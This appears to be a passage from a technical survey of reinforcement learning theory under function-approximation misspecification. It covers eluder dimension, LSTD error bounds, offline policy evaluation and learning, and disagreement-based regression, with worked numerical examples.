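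Model errors may do less harm on average than in the worst case. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) tested two variants of LSVI-UCB in simulations where each action had its own random probability, up to a limit ζ, of replacing the linear transition with a jump to an arbitrary state. Both variants still performed reasonably well for ζ between 0.05 and 0.4. The errors in these simulations were drawn at random, whereas those in the lower bounds are chosen to mislead the learner.

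For nonlinear classes, the number of features no longer measures how often a learner can be surprised. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for this purpose in 2013. Fix a precision τ. A state-action pair z is independent of a list of earlier pairs if the class contains two functions f and f′ with

√( Σ (f − f′)² over the list ) ≤ τ but |f(z) − f′(z)| > τ.

The two functions can't be distinguished using the data on the list, but they differ at z. The eluder dimension at a given precision is the length of the longest list in which every pair is independent of the pairs before it, for some τ at or above that precision. It is at most S × A for a table, of order d log(1/τ) for linear functions with d features, and of order d² for quadratic functions of the features.

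A small class can have a large eluder dimension. Take N state-action pairs and N functions, each equal to 1 at its own pair and 0 elsewhere. In supervised learning, the number of samples needed to learn this class grows with the logarithm of N, which is about 14 for a million functions. Its eluder dimension is N − 1 because, as in the hidden-action problem, observing zeros at the first pairs doesn't reveal which of the others has the 1. A neural network flexible enough to represent all N functions has an eluder dimension at least as large.

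Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, use the eluder dimension to extend LSVI-UCB to general classes. Their bonus at a state-action pair is based on how much two functions in the confidence set can disagree there. The regret grows like √K, with a factor polynomial in H and in a complexity measure that combines the eluder dimension with the logarithm of the class's effective size. They too require the class to contain the backup of every bounded function, or to approximate it everywhere when the class is misspecified. Wang and colleagues suggest that expressive neural networks approximately satisfy this condition, but a class rich enough to represent all those backups may have a large eluder dimension, which would make the regret bound large.

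Optimistic regression with general classes also extends to objectives that penalize departures from a reference policy. However, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) need separate misspecification conditions for this extension in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*.

### Errors on states that policies reach

A pointwise condition counts errors even at states that no policy can reach. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues avoided this in 2020 with PC-PG, a method that improves a policy directly. It builds a policy cover, a collection of policies whose combined visits spread over the state space, and approximates values from the data they produce. As Li and Yang describe it, the guarantee depends on a transfer error. To get this error, take a function that fits the cover's data well and average its error over the states a different policy visits.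 An error at a rarely visited state counts only in proportion to those visits.

Policy-based methods of this kind estimate values from complete observed returns, so each new policy requires fresh data. According to Li and Yang, the best such method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/η³ to come within η of the optimum, compared with 1/η² for value-based methods. At η = 0.01, that is 100 times as many samples, ignoring other factors.

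Li and Yang show that value-based methods can tolerate errors at rarely visited states and keep the 1/η² rate. They measure the error ζ by averages over the states each policy visits, and widen the confidence set by a term proportional to √(kH) × ζ. Optimism can then fail at individual states where the error is large. Li and Yang therefore imagine a second process in which the optimal policy collects the data. They prove that the learner's estimates are nearly optimistic on average over the states this policy visits, which is enough to bound the regret.

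For learners that choose among candidate models, the approximation has to be accurate only for value functions that are optimal under some candidate model, not for all bounded functions. The table lists the misspecification terms per episode, for rewards up to 1 per step and without logarithmic factors. D is the eluder dimension.

| Method | What the class must approximate | Where errors count | Loss per episode that remains |
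|---|---|---|---|
| ELEANOR | Backups of linear functions | Every pair | √d × H × I |
| Bonuses with linear features, Li and Yang | Backups of all bounded functions | Average over each policy's visits | d × H² × ζ |
| Bonuses with a general class, Li and Yang | Backups of all bounded functions | Average over each policy's visits | √D × H^1.5 × ζ |
| Candidate models, Li and Yang | Next-step averages of the candidates' optimal values | Average over each policy's visits | √D × H × ζ |

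Ignoring unreachable states improves the bound only if it reduces the error enough. With d = 100 and H = 10, the bound includes a loss of 10,000ζ for the linear bonus method and 100I for ELEANOR. The bonus method therefore has the better bound only if the averaged error ζ is less than a hundredth of the inherent Bellman error I.

### When the learner doesn't know ε

All of these confidence sets need the size of the error as an input. If the learner's guess is too low, the learner may permanently rule out good actions, as in the two-feature example. If the guess is ten times too high, the misspecification term in the regret bound is ten times larger than necessary.

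In contextual bandits, an algorithm can adapt almost fully to an unknown level of misspecification. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021), Dylan Foster and colleagues average the misspecification over the contexts and action sets that occur, so a large error in a rare context has little effect. Their method adapts optimally to this average without needing its value in advance. Even with adaptation, misspecification still adds regret of order ε√d per round. For linear contextual bandits in which an adversary chooses the losses, *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) turns an algorithm that needs to be given ε into one that doesn't, which adds logarithmic factors to the regret bound.

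For approximately linear MDPs, Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, let the user choose a tolerance. The regret after K episodes scales as

K × max(true error, tolerance),

and the algorithm doesn't need the true error as an input. Its memory and its computing time per episode stay bounded however long it runs. In exchange, the bound on average loss doesn't fall below the level set by the tolerance, even if the MDP is exactly linear.

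Li and Yang instead test a sequence of guesses for the approximation error, starting at 1 and halving the guess each epoch. Each epoch lasts 1/guess² episodes and runs an algorithm that treats the guess as the true error. The procedure then compares the average reward of the new policies with that of the previous epoch's. While the guess is above the true error, both sets of policies are close to optimal, so their average rewards differ by at most a constant multiple of the guess. If they differ by more, the guess is too small, and the learner returns to the previous epoch's policies for all remaining episodes.

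If the true error is 0.01, the last guess above it is 1/64, and the learner has used 5,461 episodes by the end of that epoch. It may continue to smaller guesses without detecting that they are too small. Each further epoch can lower the reward by at most a multiple of its guess, and since the guesses halve, these losses add up to at most a multiple of the last guess above the true error. The regret therefore has the same order as when the error is known. Li and Yang assume a fixed starting state, and the test needs a constant that depends on d and H.

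Sometimes the learner creates the misspecification and can bound it. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026) study bandits whose available actions follow a Markov chain that the learner can't influence. They replace the changing action sets with one fixed set of estimated average actions, and treat the estimation error as misspecification. The bound on this error shrinks as data accumulate, so total regret grows like √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, with no linear term.

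### Problems driven by outside randomness

In some problems the learner doesn't need optimism. For example, a shop managing its stock knows how orders and sales change the stock and what each sale earns. Only demand is uncertain, and the shop's orders don't affect it. If the shop has 3 units, orders 4 and then faces a demand of 5, it ends with 2. It can also calculate that an order of 1 would have left it with none. The shop can therefore use any observed sequence of demands to calculate how any other policy would have performed.

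Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that a purely greedy learner suffices in such problems. The outside process (here, demand) must be a Markov chain with a finite number M of states, and the learner must know the reward function and how the stock responds to orders and demand.

Their algorithm, LSVI-PE, assigns values to the situation just after an order and before the next demand. The designer picks N such situations as anchors, whose feature vectors must span all d dimensions. Before each episode, the learner estimates the demand probabilities from past counts. Working backwards, it uses them to calculate a target at every anchor and fits a linear function to these targets for each demand state. It then acts greedily, without a bonus or added noise. With high probability, its regret is at most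 of order

(H + √(N/λ)) × M × H × √K + (H/√λ) × I × K,

up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of φφᵀ over the anchors.

The linear term remains because better knowledge of demand doesn't help the class represent the values. But the factor multiplying I now depends on anchors that the designer can choose freely. In a storage problem that Liang and colleagues simulate, the features interpolate between neighbouring anchors, so λ = 1 and the remaining loss is of order H × I per episode, without a factor of √d. With poorly chosen anchors and λ = 0.0001, the bound is 100 times larger. Interpolation never extrapolates beyond the anchors, and avoiding extrapolation also kept errors small in the one-step problem.

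In the storage simulations, LSVI-PE had lower regret than an optimistic version. A greedy learner also did better than its optimistic counterpart over 250 episodes of a small tabular problem. These comparisons don't carry over to problems where the learner's actions determine what it can learn. Liang and colleagues prove that if either the dynamics or the rewards are unknown, every purely greedy algorithm has linear regret on some tabular problem, even though a table has no approximation error.

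## Evaluating a fixed policy from logged data

A learner that evaluates one given policy from a fixed dataset does not have to explore or choose actions, so with unlimited data the only remaining difficulty is approximation. Regression on the policy's true values would return the best linear fit. But the data contain only rewards and next states. Methods that use these can have much larger errors than the best linear fit, and on some datasets all of them do.

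Under a fixed policy π, the states form a Markov chain. Let V = V^π be the value function of π, μ the distribution of states in the data, and Pg(s) the expected value of a function g at the state after s. Then V = r + γPV. In this section, ‖g‖_μ is the root-mean-square size of g over μ, ΠV is the linear function closest to V in this norm, and ε = ‖V − ΠV‖_μ. If the log records another policy's actions, the same analysis applies when the learner treats each state-action pair as a state and lets π choose the next action.

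### Solving for the fixed point

Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto introduced in 1996, looks for a linear function v̂ that equals the projection of its own backup:

v̂ = Π(r + γPv̂).

For v̂ = φ·θ, this means that the remaining error r + γφ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ, multiplied by any one feature of s, must average to zero over the data. The result is d linear equations in d unknowns:

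Aθ = b, where A = E_μ[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ] and b = E_μ[φ(s) r].

If A is invertible, the solution is θ = A⁻¹b. Random next states don't bias these equations, because their features enter only linearly. Squaring the error would add a variance term that makes single-sample residuals misleading.

LSTD solves the equations directly, so it can succeed where repeated backups diverge. In the earlier two-state process, with features 1 and 2, equal data and no rewards, b is zero and A is (5 − 6γ)/2. At γ = 0.9, A is −0.2, so LSTD returns the correct weight, zero, while fitted iteration diverges. At γ = 5/6, the threshold above which fitted iteration diverges, A is zero and every weight solves the equation.

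### Data from the policy's own distribution

The classical guarantee assumes that μ is stationary, meaning that one step under π from a state drawn from μ gives another state with distribution μ. This holds for data from a long run of π itself. When μ is stationary, averaging a function over next states can't increase its root-mean-square size, so ‖Pg‖_μ ≤ ‖g‖_μ.

LSTD's error V − v̂ is the sum of V − ΠV, which no linear function can remove, and ΠV − v̂, which is linear. Least squares makes these two parts perpendicular under μ. Since ΠV = Π(r + γPV) and v̂ = Π(r + γPv̂), the linear part equals γΠP(V − v̂), and its size is at most γ‖V − v̂‖_μ. By Pythagoras's theorem,

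‖V − v̂‖²_μ ≤ ε² + γ²‖V − v̂‖²_μ, and therefore ‖V − v̂‖_μ ≤ ε/√(1−γ²).

The triangle inequality, which doesn't use the right angle, gives only the bound ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε, compared with 7.1ε when the right angle is used.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved the tighter bound in 1997. Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations*, show that no method can improve on the bound's worst case when the learner has far fewer samples than there are states. Their proof uses the birthday paradox. With a million states and well under a thousand independent samples, the learner probably never sees the same state twice, so it can't work out what happens more than one step ahead. For many problems the best factor is much smaller. If samples far outnumber states, the best factor approaches 1, because the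 learner can estimate the whole process, solve for V and project the result.

The guarantee still partly holds when the observed process isn't Markov, for example because a sensor misses part of the state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, Kara (2026) studies temporal difference learning, which adjusts θ after each transition instead of solving for it at the end. If long-run averages converge and the influence of the past fades quickly enough, θ converges to the LSTD solution for an auxiliary Markov process with the same long-run frequencies of one-step transitions as the observed process. Kara states the error bound with the factor 1/(1−γ), although the right-angle argument applies here too.

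The bound compares the estimate with the value in the auxiliary process, which may differ from the policy's real value. For a learner that remembers its last few observations and actions, Kara bounds this extra error by how strongly the likely hidden state still depends on events before that window. The paper also gives a pointwise bound for features no larger than 1. If some linear function is within λ of the auxiliary value everywhere, the estimate is within

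λ × ( 1 + (2−γ)/(1−γ) × √(d/σ) )

of it, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of E_μ[φφᵀ]. With γ = 0.99, d = 10 and σ = 0.1, this is about 1,011λ.

### Data from another distribution

With any other μ, a step of the process can increase a function's average size, so the classical argument fails. Amortila and colleagues replace that argument with an exact formula for the distance between the LSTD solution and the best linear fit.

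Write V = φ·θ* + u, where θ* gives the best fit and u is the part of V that the features can't represent. Substitute this into V = r + γPV, multiply by φ(s) and average over the data:

Aθ* + E_μ[φ(s)u(s)] − γE_μ[φ(s)u(s′)] = b.

The second term is zero because θ* is the least-squares fit. Subtracting LSTD's equation Aθ = b leaves

θ* − θ = γA⁻¹ E_μ[φ(s)u(s′)].

LSTD therefore finds the best fit if and only if u at the next state is uncorrelated with the features at the current state. Otherwise, some of the unrepresented value at the next state projects onto the current features, and A⁻¹ can magnify the resulting error.

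Suppose a customer spends 1 on a first visit and nothing on any later visit, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A new customer then has value 1 and a returning customer has value 0. The only feature is the constant 1, so the model must assign both the same value. First visits make up 99% of the records.

- The best linear fit gives every customer the value 0.99, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.1.
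- For LSTD, A = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and b = 0.99, so every customer gets the value 9.9. The root-mean-square error is about 8.9, or 90 times that of the best fit.

Based on the feature alone, each visit earns 0.99 on average and leads to another visit just like it, so LSTD adds up spending that never ends. The formula gives the same gap. The unrepresented part u is 0.01 for new customers and −0.99 for returning ones. The next visit is always from a returning customer, so E_μ[φ(s)u(s′)] is −0.99. Multiplying by γA⁻¹ = 9 gives −8.91, which is 0.99 − 9.9.

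The general bound separates the two sources of error:

‖V − v̂‖_μ ≤ ε√(1 + κ²), with κ = γ‖ΠP‖_μ / σ_A.

Here ‖ΠP‖_μ is the largest factor by which taking one step and then projecting can increase a function's root-mean-square size. The quantity σ_A is the smallest singular value of Σ^(−1/2)AΣ^(−1/2), where Σ = E_μ[φφᵀ]. σ_A measures how close A is to being singular, regardless of the features' units. In the customer example, ‖ΠP‖_μ is 10 because a large error on 1% of the records affects the next state of every record. There σ_A is 0.1, so κ is 90 and the bound is almost exact. For stationary data, the general bound is much looser than the classical one, guaranteeing only a factor of about 99 at γ = 0.99.

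LSTD can make similarly large errors on well-balanced data when A is nearly singular. An example is the earlier two-state process with features 1 and 2, now with γ = 0.83 and a reward of 0.01 in the first state. The true values are 0.01 and 0, and the best fit has a root-mean-square error of about 0.006. Here A is 0.01 and b is 0.005, so LSTD returns a weight of 0.5 and predicts values of 0.5 and 1. Its error is about 125 times that of the best fit.

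### Can another method do better?

Amortila and colleagues show that both quantities can make the problem unsolvable for every method, even if the learner sees the states themselves. Suppose the log contains only first visits and nobody knows the amount x that returning customers spend per visit. One feature fits the single recorded state exactly, so ε is zero. However, a new customer is worth 1 + 9x, and the log contains no information about x. Here ‖ΠP‖_μ is infinite while σ_A is still 0.1.

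The example of a singular A has five states, two of which never appear in the log. A random search produced transition probabilities for which ‖ΠP‖_μ is finite but A is zero. A range of multiples of the single feature are then exact value functions, each for a different choice of rewards in the two unlogged states, and the data don't determine which multiple is correct.

This result is worst-case, but *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) proves a more specific one for methods that use only low-order averages of the data, such as A and b. Whenever A is singular, a second decision problem has the same averages but different values, so any such method must fail on one of the two. The result covers LSTD and fitted Q-iteration, but not methods that minimize the Bellman residual.

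The table gives the best approximation factors that any method can guarantee with unlimited data. State aliasing means the learner sees only the features of each state, as in the customer example. The entries with κ or σ_min(A), the smallest singular value of A itself, are optimal up to constants when those factors are large. Features have length at most 1.

| Data include every state | States aliased | Factor, root-mean-square error | Factor, largest pointwise error |
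|---|---|---|---|
| Not necessarily | Yes | √(1 + κ²) | 1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A) |
| Not necessarily | No | √(1 + κ²) | 1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A) |
| Yes | Yes | √(1 + κ²) | 2/(1−γ) |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |

The paper's summary table gives 1/(2(1−γ)) for full coverage with aliasing, but the theorems prove 2/(1−γ) as both an upper and a lower bound. The table's figure can't be right in general, because it falls below 1 when γ is less than ½, and no linear estimate can have a smaller error than the best one.

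With full coverage and no aliasing, the factor is 1 because a learner with unlimited data can determine the reward and transition probabilities of every state, compute V exactly, and then project it in either norm. However, this requires enough data to learn about each state separately, which people usually use features to avoid.

Aliasing rules out this option. Suppose a second shop has customers who spend 1 on 99% of their visits, forever. Every customer is then worth 9.9, which the constant feature represents exactly. Single transitions look the same in both shops, with a payment of 1 in 99% of records and the same feature before and after. Any answer other than 9.9 has an infinite approximation factor in the second shop, because the best fit there has no error, but 9.9 is 90 times worse than the best fit in the first shop.

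That argument depends on treating any error as infinitely bad when a perfect fit exists. A learner could compromise by answering about 5.4, which limits its error to about 4.5 in either shop. That is still 45 times the error of the best fit in the first shop. The learner could tell the two shops apart from complete customer histories, but not from a log of separate transitions.

### Why the pointwise norm behaves differently

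As first visits make up more of the log, the root-mean-square factor grows without limit. When they make up 99.99% of it, the best fit has an error of only 0.01, and LSTD's error is about 900 times larger. The pointwise norm gives returning customers full weight however rare they are, so the best constant is ½, with an error of ½ for both kinds of customer. LSTD's largest error approaches 10, so the pointwise factor approaches 20, which is 2/(1−γ).

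A simple estimator achieves this factor whenever the data include every state. It treats all states with the same feature vector as one state, averages their rewards and transitions, and solves the resulting small process. The earlier bound for grouped states limits its largest error to 2ε/(1−γ), where ε is now the largest pointwise error of the best fit.

This estimator avoids the damage from a nearly singular A, but it needs enough data for every distinct feature vector. Its output may also be nonlinear in the features, and projecting it onto the linear class raises the guaranteed factor to 1 + 2/(1−γ).

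If some states are missing from the data, the factor in the pointwise norm depends on σ_min(A) but not on ‖ΠP‖_μ. This is because a small pointwise ε limits the unrepresented part u even at the missing states, whereas a small average over the data does not. With γ = 0.9 and σ_min(A) = 0.01, LSTD's factor is at most 191, and for some problems with the same σ_min(A), no method can guarantee a factor below 90.5.

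### What finite data add

Sampling error adds to the error from these factors. For stationary data, *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of samples that temporal difference learning needs to come within η of the LSTD solution. The bound grows as 1/((1−γ)²η²), multiplied by terms that depend on the features and the size of the solution. For data from another policy, the paper analyses a variant with a gradient correction. Its bound also grows as 1/η², but includes the seventh power of the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, so a ratio of 10 contributes a factor of ten million. Both bounds are on the distance to a fixed point, which may itself be far from V.

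Many older analyses use 1/σ_min(A) to describe how well the data cover the target policy. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, object that this number depends on the units of the features. Halving every feature makes it four times as large, although the learner can represent exactly the same functions. Their alternative applies when the learner needs only the policy's expected return from its starting states, whose average feature vector is φ₀:

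C = (1−γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀.

If V is exactly linear and rewards are at most 1, then with enough samples n the error in the estimated return is at most of order √(C/n)/(1−γ)², ignoring logarithmic and smaller terms. The bound requires exact linearity. In the customer example, C equals 1 for any mix of records because the single feature is constant, yet LSTD values a new customer at 9.9 instead of 1.

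## Learning a policy from logged data

Choosing a policy using logged data, unlike evaluating a given one, requires comparing many policies without knowing in advance which will matter. Guarantees for this problem therefore rely on assumptions about both what the function class can approximate and which state-action pairs the log contains.

Bellman completeness and concentrability are together enough to learn a good policy from logged data. Concentrability means that no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as it appears in the data. Under these conditions, fitted Q-iteration works, and so does a minimax method that Chen and Jiang analysed in 2019. For each candidate f, the minimax method computes regression targets by adding the reward to γ times f's largest value at the next state. It measures f's squared loss on these targets, subtracts the smallest loss that any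 function in the class attains on them, and selects the f with the smallest difference. The subtraction removes the noise from random next states. Under completeness, the best-fitting function is T f, so the difference equals f's mean squared Bellman residual, apart from sampling error.

Without completeness, a candidate with a large residual can still have a small difference, because the class may contain no function that fits the candidate's targets better.

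### Can realizability replace completeness?

Chen and Jiang conjectured that a learner could need an impractical number of samples even if the model class contains the optimal value function, Q*, and the logged data cover every policy.

In 2021 Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang found a partial way around the conjecture. Their algorithm, the Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), needs only a class that contains Q*, but it needs better data. It compares candidates in pairs:

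1. For each pair f and f′, put two state-action pairs in the same group if f gives them nearly equal values and f′ does too. If values range from 0 to 10 and "nearly equal" means within the same interval of width 0.1, there are at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 groups, however many states there are.
2. Compute the regression targets of f, average them within each group, and measure how far f is from these averages on the data.
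3. Give f the largest such distance over all opponents f′, and select the candidate with the smallest score.

Q* gets a low score against every opponent, because it is nearly constant within each group and its targets average to its own values. The winner must therefore also have a low score, including against Q*. In the grouping built from the winner and Q*, both functions nearly equal the group averages of their own targets. A backup followed by averaging within groups shrinks the largest difference between two functions by a factor of γ, so it leaves only one function unchanged, and the winner must be close to Q*.

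For a target accuracy η, the number of groups grows as 1/η² and each group needs its own data, so the sample size grows as 1/η⁴. BVFT also tolerates a pointwise error in Q*, but its bound multiplies that error by factors that depend on the horizon and coverage.

The better data are necessary because averaging within groups mixes transitions from many state-action pairs. The resulting process can visit states in proportions that no real policy produces, and ordinary concentrability doesn't limit those proportions. Xie and Jiang use the stricter condition from Munos and Szepesvári, which limits every transition probability relative to the data. If individual transitions satisfy this limit, so does any mixture of them, but the limit is hard to meet when transitions are deterministic.

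Dylan Foster and colleagues proved the original conjecture later in 2021. Under ordinary concentrability, the number of samples a learner needs can grow with the number of states, even if the class contains the value function of every policy. Part of the difficulty comes from what they call over-coverage, where a log satisfies concentrability but also contains many states that no policy can reach. The learner may be unable to tell transitions from those states apart from the ones that matter until it has seen individual states repeatedly.

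Many classes lie between these extremes. Andrea Zanette showed in 2023 that a learner can succeed with a realizable but incomplete class if the class isn't too badly misaligned with its own Bellman backups. In the bounds, the misalignment multiplies the statistical error and there is no inherent Bellman error term, so the loss still goes to zero with more data.

The minimax method shows how this can happen. Suppose that, for every f, the class's best fit to f's targets leaves an error of at most β² times f's mean squared residual. The difference the method computes is then at least (1−β²) times that residual. Q* has a difference of zero, so the selected function's squared residual is at most the statistical error divided by 1−β². In the two-state process on which fitted Q-iteration diverges, with equal data on both states, β² is 0.2 for γ = 0.5, so the bound is 1.25 times the statistical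 error. For γ = 0.9, β² is about 0.95 and the factor is 21. At γ = 5/6, β² is 1, so every weight fits its own targets as well as the class allows, and the data can't identify the right one.

### Whole trajectories instead of separate transitions

For linear classes, logging whole episodes can make up for missing completeness. Foster and colleagues' lower bound for linear classes applies to logs of separate transitions. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) prove in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that polynomially many samples are enough if the log contains whole episodes, the data satisfy concentrability, and every Q^π is linear in known features.

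A small example shows why such a class can fail to be complete. In some state, going up earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while going down earns 0.5 immediately and 0.5 at the next step. Both actions are worth 1 under every policy, so they can share the same feature and every Q^π is still linear. The backup of the zero function is just the immediate reward, which differs between the two actions. No function of the shared feature can represent that difference, so the backup is outside the class.

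The learner can skip every state where the choice of action changes the value by at most α, and doing so loses at most Hα. To compute a target for an earlier step, it follows the recorded episode through the skipped states, adds up the rewards along the way, and uses its value estimate only at the first state it doesn't skip. With these longer steps, the backup of any bounded function is linear. The calculation needs consecutive rewards from one episode, which a log of separate transitions doesn't provide.

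The learner has to find a rule for which states to skip, and about 4d log log d + 16 weight vectors per step are enough to describe a suitable one. It computes a value estimate for every rule that passes a test on the data, then acts on the estimate that is highest at the starting state. This optimistic choice is safe because the data cover all policies, so each of these estimates is close to the value of some policy the learner could follow.

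The guarantee allows approximate linearity, but the error has to be tiny. To come within η of the optimum, Tkachuk and colleagues need a pointwise error ε of at most about

η² / (C² H⁵ d²),

up to logarithmic factors. With C = 2, H = 10, d = 10 and η = 1, a tenth of the value range, this is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Solving for η gives a loss of order C × d × H^2.5 × √ε, so the bound grows with the square root of the error.

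*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, by Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), extends the method to estimating the value of a given policy. The learner must also know the policy that produced the log and needs about C⁵H⁷d³/η² episodes. The theorem assumes exact linearity, although according to the paper, minor changes to the proof would allow some approximation error. A tighter analysis in the same paper reduces the requirement for learning a policy from C⁴H⁷d⁴/η² to C³H⁷d³/η² episodes. In the example, that is still 80 billion episodes, ignoring constant factors. Nobody knows a computationally efficient version of the policy-learning method.

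Data from whole episodes doesn't help in general under assumptions weaker than every policy having a linearly realizable value function. Tkachuk and colleagues list lower bounds for trajectory data in two such cases, one where only the evaluated policy has a realizable value function, and one where all policies do but the function class isn't linear.

### Regression can put its errors in the wrong place

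Least squares can amplify approximation error even when the class is nearly complete and the data have good coverage. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) isolate this problem in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They study ordinary regression in which the input distribution changes between training and testing, but no input is more than C times as frequent in testing as in training. They assume that some function in the class is within ε of the target everywhere, so its squared error is at most ε² under any distribution. Least squares can still select a function with a squared test error of almost Cε², even with unlimited data.

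For example, let the target be 0 everywhere and let the class contain two functions. The flat function equals 0.05 everywhere. The spiked function equals 0 on 99% of the training data and slightly less than 0.5 on the other 1%. The flat function has a mean squared error of 0.0025, and the spiked function's is slightly lower, so least squares selects the spiked function. If a new policy spends all its time in the 1%, then C = 100 and the spiked function's mean squared error under that policy is almost 0.25, almost 100 times that of the flat function.

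Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. More data doesn't prevent it, because the spiked function has the smaller average error. The result also depends on how we measure ε. If we know only that some function in the class has a small average error on the training data, the class might contain the spiked function alone, and a learner that must return a member of the class would have to return it.

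### Comparing functions only where they disagree

The spiked function wins by being slightly better on 99% of the data, where both functions are good enough. Disagreement-based regression ignores such small advantages. It compares the losses of two functions only at inputs where their predictions differ by at least τ = 3ε. Each function's score is its average excess loss over its strongest rival, and the learner selects the function with the lowest score:

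minimize over f: max over g of the average of 1[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ ] × { (f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)² }.

The indicator 1[...] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, τ is 0.15. The two functions differ by 0.05 on most of the data, which is below τ and so doesn't count. On the remaining 1%, they differ by almost 0.45 and the flat function is far better, so the spiked function has a positive score. The flat function has a score of zero, from the comparison with itself, so the learner selects that function.

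The general argument takes four steps. Let f̄ be a function in the class that is within ε of the target everywhere, and let f̂ be the selected function.

1. Where some f differs from f̄ by at least 3ε, f is at least 2ε away from the target. At every input that counts, f̄ therefore has the lower expected loss, and no rival can beat it except through sampling noise.
2. The score of f̂ is no higher than that of f̄. Where the two disagree, the excess squared error of f̂, averaged over the training data, is therefore at most of order log(|F|/δ)/n.
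3. Everywhere else, f̂ is within 3ε of f̄ and so within 4ε of the target. Its squared error there is at most 16ε² under any distribution.
4. A change of distribution can multiply the excess in step 2 by at most C. The squared error of f̄ itself adds at most ε².

With high probability, the squared test error is therefore at most

17ε² + constant × C × log(|F|/δ)/n.

The factor C now multiplies only the statistical term, which shrinks with more data. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the bound approaches 0.0425 as the data grows, compared with 0.25 for least squares. Suppose outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1, the class has a million functions, and δ = 0.05. Then ten million samples bring the statistical term below 0.01.

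Disagreement-based regression has the better limit only when C exceeds 17. A variant lowers this factor from 17 to 10 but converges more slowly, and the best possible factor is unknown. The learner can also adapt to an unknown ε with nearly the same guarantee. The main drawback is that the objective is hard to optimize, because the indicator makes it discontinuous and nonconvex. Amortila and colleagues leave a practical version for future work.

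To learn a policy offline, they add the indicator to the minimax method. Some f̄ in the class must be within ε of its own backup, and the backup of every f must be within ε of the class, both in the largest pointwise error. Under concentrability,

loss ≤ constant × [ ε/(1−γ) + √(C log(|F|/δ)/n)/(1−γ) ].

The standard minimax method has the same statistical term, but its approximation term is √C × ε/(1−γ). For C = 100, this is ten times as large, ignoring constants.

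### Coverability and the √d lower bound

An online learner has no fixed dataset, but the process may still allow good coverage. Coverability is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. For one step of an episode, it equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair. This sum can be small even when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a robot is always in one of ten situations and sees a random camera image of its current one. However many images are possible, the highest probabilities of reaching each image add up to at most 10, so with four actions the coverability is at most 40.

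Amortila and colleagues add the disagreement test to GOLF, an optimistic algorithm that keeps every value function whose Bellman errors on past data are small. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution that achieves the good coverage. With rewards that total at most 1 per episode and coverability C, the regret over K episodes is at most of order

ε × H × K + H × √(C × K),

up to logarithmic factors. The loss that remains per episode is of order εH, without a factor of √C or √d.

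This result is compatible with the earlier one, that a learner may have to lose about ε√d, up to logarithmic factors, unless it takes exponentially many samples. The two results measure coverage differently. The hidden-action problem with d = 801 and a tolerance of 2ε has about 7 × 10¹⁰ actions. Any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1 in 7 × 10¹⁰, so concentrability and coverability are both at least 7 × 10¹⁰. The statistical term then requires tens of billions of samples, as the lower bound requires.

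Coverage of the features is far better in the same problem. With an optimal design over a few thousand actions, the mean squared value of any linear function under another policy is at most 801 times its mean squared value on the data. The factor √d is unavoidable for learners that rely on this weaker kind of coverage. A learner can avoid it when the data cover the state-action pairs themselves, because it can detect large errors at individual pairs.

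With such coverage and enough data, a learner could also keep a table of values and have no approximation error, but the number of samples it needs would grow with the number of states. Disagreement-based regression avoids both the error amplification and the dependence on the number of states. It's still unclear whether the factor H in the online bound is necessary.

### Pessimism when the log covers only some policies

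Concentrability is a strong assumption. Golowich and Moitra point out that a driving dataset is unlikely to contain many cars going off a cliff. A log of competent behaviour may cover good policies well but barely cover bad ones. A greedy learner then tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated, because the log contains too little data to correct the error.

The usual remedy is pessimism. The learner scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data and chooses the one with the highest score. A poorly covered policy has a wide range of possible values, so its score is low. The resulting guarantees compare the learned policy with any policy π that the log covers, even if the log doesn't cover the others.

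For linear classes, Golowich and Moitra measure the coverage of π by

C(π) = Σₕ √( φ̄ₕᵀ Gₕ⁻¹ φ̄ₕ ),

where φ̄ₕ is the average feature vector of π at step h and Gₕ is the sum of φφᵀ over the step-h data, divided by n. Only the average features of π need coverage. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its expected loss relative to any π is at most

C(π) × (a polynomial in d and H) × (√I + 1/√n),

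where I is the inherent Bellman error. Even for I = 0, this was the first guarantee under linear completeness that required coverage of only one policy.

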